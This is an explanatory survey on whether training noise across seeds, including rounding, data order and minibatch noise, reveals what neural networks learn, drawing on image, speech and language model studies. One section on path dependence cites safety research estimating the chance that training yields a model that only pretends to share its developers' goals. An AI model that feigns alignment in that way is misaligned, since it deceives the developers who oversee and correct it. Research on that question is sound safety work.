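# Can training noise be read as a signal about what a neural network has learned?

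## What training noise is and what reading it would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets these weights, using random numbers at several points. A seed is the number that fixes those random choices, so two training runs with the same data, code and settings but different seeds produce different networks. Researchers mostly treat the difference as a nuisance, so they train several copies, average the scores and report an error bar. Fewer researchers treat it as data and ask whether the variation between networks, or the way one network fluctuates during training, carries information about the computation inside.

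In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new copies of a small language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, adding to the one copy that already existed at each size. Two of the 160-million-parameter copies, for example, trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of English text and differed only in their starting weights and the make-up of their batches. They score similarly on multiple-choice tests (only two of all fifty runs were outliers for their size), but their individual answers match much less well. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On two benchmarks of science questions, the typical value between copies settled at about 0.5.

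Accuracy does not show this because it measures how many mistakes a model makes, not which ones. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with two different boundaries between red and blue points that misclassify the same number of points.

A kappa of 0.5 could mean that the two models work out their answers in different ways, or that they work them out in the same way and differ only on the questions where both are close to guessing.

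### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the usual sources of training noise in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the training examples. In image work, it often also applies a random crop or left-right flip to each picture before use (data augmentation). Dropout, a common guard against memorising the training set, switches off a random subset of units at each step. The hardware also adds unintended randomness.

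Hardware noise comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, and fast libraries can combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen measured a discrepancy of 0.003% in one such operation.

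Fixing the seeds does not always remove this. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation, and its runs repeat exactly when all three are fixed. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), removing all randomness from the training algorithm also made runs identical on an ordinary processor, but runs on specialised chips still differed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. Determinism means that one machine gives the same result every time, and reproducibility means that different machines give the same result to the last bit. Even the random numbers produced from the same seed differ between a standard processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. To solve this, they used a library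 that forces one order of addition and one stream of random numbers everywhere, with some loss of speed. With it they trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose individual training steps anyone can replay and check. An experiment meant to vary only the data order therefore has to control the arithmetic too.

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers for each source of training noise, keeping everything else fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware rounding. When all four varied together, it was 0.26. If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47. The combined figure is lower because small differences grow during training, so any one source is enough to produce nearly the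 whole spread.

Language models seem to behave similarly, though the evidence is thinner. For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 with both seeds varied, 0.0076 with only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 with only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially even with the data order fixed. Very short training is a partial exception. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, varying only the starting weights gave a spread of 0.38 points after 4 passes through the data, compared with 0.45 when all sources varied. After 64 passes, the spreads were 0.158 and 0.160.

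*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested whether a good seed is good because of its starting weights. It split ten seeds into their starting weights and data orders, trained all ninety mixed pairs from scratch, and measured how well each model generalised after fine-tuning, a second and narrower round of training. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12), or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). Good results came from particular combinations of the two, although with one run per pair the experiment cannot separate a true interaction from noise that the two seeds do not control.

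### The update rule

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step against the gradient reduces the loss. Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead, and its rule is

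θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η (∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ)

Here θₖ are the weights after k steps, η is the step size, ∇L(θₖ) is the true gradient on all the data, and ξₖ is the minibatch noise, which is the batch's gradient minus the true one. To get the new weights, training multiplies the sum of the true gradient and the minibatch noise by the step size and subtracts the result from the old weights.

Suppose there are four training examples, and their gradients for one weight are 3, 5, 1 and −1. The true gradient is the average, 2. A batch of the first two examples gives 4, so the noise is +2. A batch of the last two gives 0, so the noise is −2. With a step size of 0.1, the first batch moves the weight by −0.4 and the second doesn't move it at all. The full data would move it by −0.2.

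The noise averages to zero when batches are chosen at random. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) states this as an assumption and gives a formula for the noise's covariance, which describes how large the noise is in each direction and how its components vary together. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this covariance is inversely proportional to the batch size when examples are drawn independently, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise.

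Minibatch noise could be informative because its covariance depends on how the examples' gradients differ at the current weights, even though the random draw of a batch contains nothing about the task. If every example has a gradient of 5 for some weight, the noise there is zero. If half have +5 and half −5, the noise is large but the average gradient is zero, so an observer who saw only the average would think that weight no longer mattered.

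A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the curvature along a direction v of length one is vᵀHv. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) analyses a model in which the variance of the gradient noise in any direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, up to constants.

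### What there is to find inside

A mechanism is the series of internal steps a network uses to turn an input into an output. Most of the language models in this literature are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head is the transformer component that moves information between positions in the sequence. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out one task. One well-known circuit uses two attention heads in different layers to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

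Researchers also look for features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that represent a property of the input, such as being in French. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, though they then interfere with each other. This is called superposition, and because of it single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

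Researchers use activation patching to test how a component affects the output, which none of this establishes. They run the network on one input, copy some of its internal values into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes. The copied values can also come from a different checkpoint.

### Different weights, same function

Comparing two runs weight by weight looks like the obvious way to measure how different they are, and it fails for a simple reason. A layer of hidden neurons contributes a sum of the form

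f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and offset of neuron j, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and aⱼ holds the neuron's outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap neurons 1 and 2, together with everything attached to them, and the list of weights changes while the output stays the same for every input, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out. The survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, shows that the heads within an attention layer permit the same swap.

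According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a plain network whose hidden layers have n₁, n₂, … neurons has at least n₁! × n₂! × … such copies, which is more than 10¹⁵⁷ for a single layer of 100 neurons. In some networks, the weights can also vary continuously without changing the network's output. For example, if a neuron uses the common ReLU function, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling the neuron's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

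Neuron 7 in one run therefore has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another, and two networks far apart in weight space may compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Before comparing internals across seeds, a researcher has to match up the neurons or use a quantity that doesn't depend on their order, such as the outputs or the loss. Reordering the neurons also leaves the overall set of curvatures unchanged, but the doubling-and-halving trick does not.

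### Where to look, and what would count as reading it

Noise shows up in five places, and each calls for a different kind of measurement.

- Between runs. Train the same recipe with several seeds and compare the results. The spread that appears when nothing but the seed changes is the noise floor, and any claimed effect has to exceed it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens this to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler; in that project the spread from training was about twice the error bar that people usually quote.
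- Within one run, as fluctuation of the gradient, the loss or the weights from step to step. This needs one training run but a lot of logging.
- In samples around a finished network. Here the researcher adds the noise on purpose, drawing weight settings near the trained ones, with low-loss settings more likely (posterior sampling), and records what changes from draw to draw.
- In the final weights. Nothing fluctuates any more, but part of the irregularity of the starting weights and of training can remain as frozen noise.
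- In the measuring tool. An SAE starts from random weights of its own, so two SAEs trained on one unchanged model can return different features. That variation belongs to the instrument, and mistaking it for a fact about the model is an easy error to make.

A claim to have read the noise in any of these places can have a weak or a strong meaning, and three tests distinguish the possibilities.

1. Prediction: the noise predicts some property of the network, such as an ability it has or will soon acquire. The prediction should hold on runs that played no part in finding the pattern. With ten seeds and twenty candidate statistics, one will probably look significant by luck.
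2. Mechanism: where the noise differs, the internal steps differ too. "The same steps" always means the same down to some level of detail, since an explanation of a network holds only at a given precision, as the essay *Dmitry's Koan* argues.
3. Intervention: someone changes the mechanism in question, or the noise, and the other responds as the claimed link requires.

Noise can pass the prediction test without causing anything. Corlouer and colleagues study simplified networks that have no nonlinear function between layers. In these networks, the noise along a feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature, so the noise is a sign of progress. But the networks learn the same features in the same order when trained without noise, so they don't need it to learn them.

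Training noise can predict a network's behavior without revealing the mechanism behind it. In an invented case, a laboratory trains a hundred small transformers to add two-digit numbers, varying only the seed. All of them get about 2% of sums wrong. In half the runs, the loss fluctuates noticeably more over the last thousand steps. On a fresh set of seeds, the size of these fluctuations reliably predicts which networks are overconfident, meaning that they put 99% probability on answers where the others put 80%. This result passes the prediction test and is useful to know.

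Then the researchers trace the computation. In both groups, one head retrieves the units digits, another retrieves the tens, and the same kind of small circuit works out the carry. The only difference is that the noisier networks have larger weights in the final layer, which multiply every score by a constant. This makes the networks overconfident, so their mistakes raise the loss more and the loss swings more from batch to batch. Scaling down the final layer removes both the overconfidence and the swings without changing how the networks add. The noise reflected the scale of the final layer, so anyone who had taken it as evidence of two ways of adding would have been wrong, even though the correlation replicated.

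Real models may already contain something of this kind. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain fingerprints of their training seed. A fingerprint predicts which run a model came from, but it does not show whether that model computes anything differently than models from other runs do.

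## How far training runs diverge, and how much of it shows in behaviour

Summers and Dinneen found that rounding errors alone can produce nearly the full spread between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports the same effect from multiplying a single randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training, with everything else, including the seed, unchanged. The networks classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks gave different labels to 5.14% of the test photographs, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained from entirely different seeds. Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from training amplifying the original difference, whose size hardly matters.

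### How a small change grows

The update rule gives a first idea of how this amplification could work. Suppose two copies of a network see the same batches, and call the difference between their weights after k steps δₖ. While δₖ is small, the two gradients differ by about Hδₖ, where H is the Hessian, so

δₖ₊₁ ≈ δₖ − ηHδₖ

Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the factor is 0.9 and the difference shrinks. Where the loss bends downward with a curvature of −1, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps enlarge the difference nearly 14,000 times. Very sharp upward curvature also enlarges it. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so the difference flips sign and grows at every step.

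If the curvature stayed fixed, the distance between the copies would grow exponentially. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for this in real training and did not find it. The copies move apart throughout training, but more slowly than the simple equation predicts, and the team does not settle what the mechanism is.

Their experiment removes all randomness except a small perturbation to the weights. They train a network to some step t, copy it, and perturb the copy. Then they train both to the end with identical batches and identical image crops and flips. The perturbation is either an extra gradient step on one random batch, rescaled to a chosen size, or random noise spread over all directions. They vary its timing and its size, which they express as a fraction of the scale of the network's random starting weights.

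### Measuring the gap between two networks

The simplest of the team's four measures is the straight-line distance between the two sets of final weights. As the previous section explained, this distance can be large even when the two networks compute the same function, so it is not enough on its own.

Next comes the loss barrier. Take the straight line in weight space from network θ to network θ′, and compute the loss of the blended networks along it. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the matching blend of the two end losses:

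barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of [ L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′) ]

Suppose one network has a loss of 0.10, the other has 0.20, and the network halfway between them has 1.15. The average of the two end losses is 0.15, so the excess at the halfway point is 1.00. If no other point on the line has a larger excess, the barrier is 1.00. A high barrier means a ridge separates the two networks, while a barrier near zero suggests that they lie in one valley of the loss and means that averaging their weights gives a working network.

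A ridge can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. If θ′ is θ with its neurons in a different order, the network halfway between them averages unrelated neurons and performs badly. The third measure is therefore the barrier that remains after an algorithm reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Kwok and colleagues do not report the weight distance after this matching because earlier work found that matching barely reduces it.

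The last measure, angular CKA, compares the two networks' patterns of activity in a late layer as they process the same images. It is 0 when the patterns match perfectly and π/2 when they have nothing in common. Reordering the neurons does not change it.

### Sensitivity falls quickly

On CIFAR-10, perturbing the starting weights by 0.01% of their scale led to large barriers at the end of a 25,000-step run. Changing a single weight was enough to produce them. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through, only a perturbation of 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier. The networks all reached between 88% and 90% accuracy, so the divergence can't be detected from accuracy alone.

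At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation made little difference, since random noise and an extra gradient step both led to high barriers. The cause was therefore the state of the untrained network rather than anything special about the perturbation. Later in training the direction did matter, and networks tolerated random noise better than an extra gradient step of the same size.

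A longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the step size rises gradually), larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive to perturbations, while Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, made it more sensitive. Combining the wide, shallow design with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but it did not remove the barriers that follow a perturbation at the very start of training.

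Matching the neurons did not lower the barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies learned different functions, rather than storing the same function in different orders. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the algorithm finds a good matching but not necessarily the best one. Their other evidence also supports it. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar internal activity, and averaging the outputs of a less similar pair gave a more accurate classifier, which is what happens when two models make different mistakes. However, this accuracy gain did not appear when the team fine-tuned larger image models on a harder dataset. Even pairs with no barrier had somewhat different activity, so the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same answers.

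Weight distance was the least dependable of these measures. It correlated closely with the barrier in the small image classifiers, but weakly or not at all in fine-tuned language models.

### The case that the variation is harmless

Networks that learn different functions can still be equally good, and the best argument that they are comes from a 2023 paper. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers for 64 passes through the data, changing only the seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and a few exceeded 95%. Someone who tried many seeds and kept the best could report about 10% fewer errors than average.

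The paper checks whether these lucky networks are better by splitting the 10,000 test images into two halves. If a seed produces a better network, a high score on one half should go with a high score on the other. This happens after short training, but almost never after 64 passes. At that point, the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A lucky seed's score therefore fails the prediction test on fresh images from the same source.

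The explanation is that errors on different images are nearly independent across runs. Most images are misclassified by almost all runs or almost none, but some are close calls. In one example, 36.2% of runs labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

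A test score then behaves like the average of 10,000 separate coin flips, each with its own bias. That assumption predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and the measured value is 0.149 points. The small excess reflects real differences in quality. Subtracting the variances gives these differences a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. After only 4 passes, the same calculation gives 0.52 points, so networks with little training differ more in quality.

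For tasks with two classes, the spread across runs can be derived from the error rate alone if training is class-wise calibrated. This means that among the images that a given share of runs label "positive", the same share really are positive.

Suppose we pick one of these images and one run at random. The run is wrong if it labels a positive image negative or a negative image positive. Each of these errors has probability q(1−q), so the total chance of an error is 2q(1−q).

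Now keep the image fixed and let only the run vary. Whatever the true label, the run is right or wrong like a coin with bias q, and the variance of such a coin is q(1−q). That is exactly half the error probability. Averaging over all images, the variance per image is half the error rate. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of an average over n images is the per-image variance divided by n, so

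variance of the test error ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 6% and 10,000 test examples, the variance between runs is 0.06 / 20,000 = 0.000003, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0017, or about 0.17 percentage points. Two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by a quarter of a point without either being better.

The result depends on the independence assumption. Without it, the formula has a second term, almost exactly equal to the variance of the networks' true error rates. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* tested the formula without this term on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes. This shorter formula accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks. With more than two classes, the proof gives only a lower limit, the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the ordinary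 ten-class task, this limit is about 0.075 points, half the actual spread.

Two runs disagree about an image with probability 2q(1−q), where q is the fraction of runs that label it positive. If the runs are calibrated, this is also the chance of an error. Calibrated runs therefore disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, which Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 for any number of classes. Close calls are enough to produce frequent disagreement, so disagreement alone is not evidence that the runs work in different ways. The independence of their errors is mild evidence that they don't. If some runs relied on texture and others on shape, a run that got one texture-dependent image right would be more likely to get others right.

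### Where the harmless picture fails

The results so far are for test images from the same source as the training images. The same paper also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own test images, 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same objects, and about 0.18 points on two other unusual test sets. Runs that did well on the sketches also tended to do well on a second set that contains many sketch-like images, though the link was modest, explaining 14% of the variation. They did no better on photographs of objects in odd positions. This is an early sign that the variation reflects something specific, perhaps how much a network relies on outlines, but the study did not look inside the networks to check.

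Unstable fine-tuning is the other exception. In the paper's 1,000 runs fine-tuning the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, true accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 points for the large one. Trying several seeds and keeping the best therefore makes sense for the large version, but for the base version it mostly selects the run that happened to suit the validation set.

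The clearest recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a 2-billion-parameter speech model to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, repeating the process with six random seeds. The word error rate on held-out audiobook recordings differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers with many accents, the gap was 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

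All the runs started from the weights of the same released model, so the seed could affect them only through data order and dropout. When the team switched dropout off and retrained four of the seeds, between 78% and 96% of the spread remained, depending on the measure. Data order is the likely cause of the remaining spread, although the team did not control hardware rounding.

Part of the gap between 0.04 and 8.57 arises because Common Voice is harder, which leaves more room for scores to vary. As a share of the average error rate, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty explains some of this increase, but the change in the kind of speech explains most of it.

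If scores vary between seeds only because the test set is finite, a larger test set should reduce that variation. Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings fell ninefold, but the ratio between the worst and best accent group varied almost as much between seeds as before (its standard deviation fell from 1.273 to 1.219). The models really did differ in how they treated accents. Much of this difference reflected overall accuracy, however, since the ratio rose and fell almost in step with a seed's total error.

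The gap between ethnic groups depended less on overall accuracy. The team compared the influence of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio before the language model receives it. Across three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. For the age and gender gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. The team ran each combination only once, so these percentages are rough.

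More data helped, but not steadily. At 960 hours, with more varied recordings, the seed outweighed compression on 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the spread between seeds, and training for three passes instead of one increased it again. The models had the audiobook task in common, but the training data left their handling of other voices largely to chance. We don't know whether this difference in behaviour reflects a difference in mechanism. When the team froze either of the two parts it was training, most of the spread remained, so no single component was responsible.

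### The noise floor, and what contributes to it

The noise floor sets a threshold for comparing two recipes. If results from a single recipe have standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation √2 σ, and 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or 2.77σ. For the ethnicity gap in the speech study, σ was 0.108, so two models with one run each must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference can be distinguished from seed noise. If σ is estimated from six runs and the results follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

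Image generators are usually scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better. Researchers often get an error bar by generating several batches of images from one network. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator with 25 seeds and drew ten batches of images from each resulting network. The mean FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between networks and 0.137 between batches from a single network, so the usual error bar misses most of the uncertainty.

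Besides random starting weights and data order, this kind of generator has a third source of randomness, the fresh noise that training adds to the images at every step. The team also varied one source at a time while holding the others fixed.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | As a share of the full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added during training | 0.336 | 77% |
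| Starting weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51% |
| Hardware rounding only | 0.047 | 11% |

These are shares of the standard deviation, not of the variance. Squaring them gives 59%, 45% and 25% of the variance for the three intended sources, which still adds up to 129%. The sources overlap because, as with the image classifiers in the previous section, they all contribute to the same process of divergence. The fraction of the noise that comes from the starting weights therefore cannot be cleanly separated here. Data order also had an uneven effect, with most runs scoring almost the same and a few clearly worse.

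In the small classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, rounding alone produced nearly the whole spread. In these generators, rounding pushed the final weights apart by 5% to 6% of their total length, yet the FID score surprisingly varied less than it does between batches of images from one network. FID summarises a whole collection of images, so two generators could produce different individual pictures and still receive the same score.

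The spread stayed between 1% and 2% of the score even with larger models and longer training. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any gap smaller than about 1.3% as inconclusive. This rule is lenient, because 1.3% is a single standard deviation, and two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than that nearly half the time. Under the 2.77σ standard, the threshold would be about 1.2 FID points, or 3.5%.

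### Ten seeds of one language model

Standard deviations work well for runs that scatter evenly around an average. They describe a set of runs badly when most agree and one or two fail, or when the results have two peaks because some runs gain an ability and others don't. The PolyPythias models, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, show how often language model training goes wrong in these ways.

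Most of the divergence between training runs does not show in behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech or the names of people and places, from language models' internal activity. Across random seeds, this information appeared from about step 1,000 and was mostly in place by step 10,000. Agreement between runs on individual test answers peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to 0.5 as the models improved. The team suspects the early peak arose because all the models were giving the same wrong default answers. High agreement between runs can therefore mean that none of them has learned much yet.

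Both outliers were 410-million-parameter models, trained with seeds 3 and 4. Their losses spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. To see whether the problem was detectable earlier in the weights, the team computed simple statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the normal way, and later fell back to an earlier state. They began to deviate long before their test scores got worse.

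The time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten 410-million-parameter runs, but this figure measures fit on those same ten runs, and two extreme runs dominate it. Among the 160-million-parameter runs, which had no outliers, the same method accounted for 3%. More encouragingly, states learned from most of the smaller models also picked out the two failures. But a reliable forecast needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much by stopping a bad run. The weights therefore carry a sign of a failing run, but nothing yet connects that sign to a particular circuit. Van der Wal and colleagues note that making the connection may require intervening in training.

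### The dispute over path dependence

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated a more general version of this question, whether the route that training takes affects where it ends. Hubinger (2022) set out a scenario for each answer in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, because the evidence did not settle which was right. He wanted to estimate the chance that training produces a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. A follow-up post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, and turned the scenarios into claims that experiments could check.

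Under high path dependence, the circuits a network learns early differ between runs and remain at the end of training. A check halfway through training would then be a good guide to the finished model, but two laboratories using nearly the same training procedure could end up with models that behave differently. Under low path dependence, runs reach much the same result whatever path they take. Better circuits replace the early ones late in training, so a halfway check could be worthless.

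One commenter on the post expected "basically no path dependence" in most current designs, because researchers replicate each other's results so reliably. Another offered to bet against this and pointed to a small network trained on toy data. A penalty on large weights, applied for the first 100 steps and then removed, left the network with a different decision boundary from one trained without it, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 further steps. The first commenter accepted the example but not the conclusion. A deliberate intervention can produce a result that chance almost never would, so a training process can be steerable and still give the same result on every ordinary run.

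Results since then support a compromise that a third commenter suggested at the time, that path dependence is low for the loss but higher for particular behaviours. After long training, accuracy on familiar data is almost the same for every seed, but behaviour on unfamiliar data can differ a great deal, as it did in the speech models. The main argument for low path dependence is that headline scores replicate, but this provides little evidence about behaviour that the scores don't cover.

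The evidence fits less well with the idea that path dependence is a single scale. The post left open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs trade off. On a single scale they should, because if runs differ from one another, what distinguishes each run should be visible early. In the image generators, runs differed persistently, but the ranking of seeds did not predict the final ranking well until about 1 million of 2 million steps. In the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, a small perturbation stopped mattering very early, so the valley in which a network ends up seems to be settled long before its exact score. Neither study followed individual circuits, which would be necessary to test the post's claims about circuits surviving or disappearing.

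Robert Kirk argued in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) that the result of fine-tuning depends less on the path taken when the original model was trained for longer. He drew on studies in which separately fine-tuned copies of BERT often had barriers between them, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model trained for much longer, did not. Training of the large language models of the time stopped well before their loss levelled off, so he expected fine-tuning them to give varied results.

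Kwok and colleagues later tested models at several stages of their original training. Longer training made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, as Kirk predicted, but not always for language models. When the team fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the longest-trained version had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. OLMo, a billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer training in some cases. The team suggests that a model can fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle when trained on something else, but has not tested this explanation.

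## Runs that gain a capability and runs that miss it

Suppose a laboratory trains many networks with the same recipe but different seeds, then tests each one on the same skill. If 30% of them score 0.90 and the other 70% score 0.25, the average is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.445, although no network scores near that. A plot of the individual scores shows two separate peaks, but a reader given only the average and the standard deviation, about 0.30, might assume the scores are scattered broadly around 0.445.

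An average can also hide whether a new recipe improved the successful runs or produced more of them. If the average rises to 0.475, the successful runs may now score 1.00 instead of 0.90 and still make up 30% of all runs. Or they may still score 0.90 but now make up about 35% of runs.

Two peaks in the results across seeds suggest a difference in mechanism more strongly than a wide spread does, because the successful networks may contain a part that the others lack. But two peaks are easy to miss with only a few seeds. If the success rate is 30%, all five seeds in a set of five will fail about 17% of the time. Ten seeds will include at most one success about 15% of the time, and a researcher could easily dismiss a single success as an outlier.

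### Sudden jumps and the share of successful runs

Some skills seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. One explanation is that only models of that size have the capacity to learn the skill. Another is that the scoring makes a small, steady improvement look sudden. If a 40-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the accuracy per digit from 95% to 99% raises the share of correct answers from 13% to 67%, assuming independent errors.

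*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third explanation. Each run really does either learn the skill or miss it, but the probability of learning it changes gradually with model size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so their plots show a jump wherever a successful run happens to follow a failed one. If a larger model raised the success rate in the example above from 45% to 55%, the average score would rise only from 0.54 to 0.61, but the median score would jump from 0.25 to 0.90.

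To test this, the team trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters. As size increased, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly grew gradually, but the most common score jumped. The smallest networks never succeeded, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. There seems to be a minimum size, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

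On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the average score fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among runs that scored above 50%, however, the average rose throughout. The dip occurred entirely because fewer runs succeeded, so someone looking only at the overall average would have concluded that wider networks were worse at counting.

The team also checked whether the scoring had created the clusters. The clusters remained when they instead took the highest loss on any single token in each addition answer, which involves no pass/fail threshold, and averaged it over the test set.

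### Rebuilding the top of a language model eighty times

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two trained models, the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer, which turns internal activity into a score for each token, to random weights. Then they trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They report 80 random restarts for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

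With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most restarts of the smaller model scored near 0% on the exam. With 10%, one cluster of restarts stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all restarts scored around 25% or better. All restarts of the larger model reached that level with only 10%, but it also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

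Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores near 0% is not producing valid answers. The gap between the clusters therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the answer format, which is a modest but real capability. Only scores clearly above 25% show that a model also recovered some knowledge.

The two peaks also appeared in the loss on the exam answers. The team applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, a single-peaked distribution would be very unlikely to produce so large a departure (p < 0.001). The general training loss formed one smooth peak across the 80 restarts, so the unsuccessful models had not simply failed to train.

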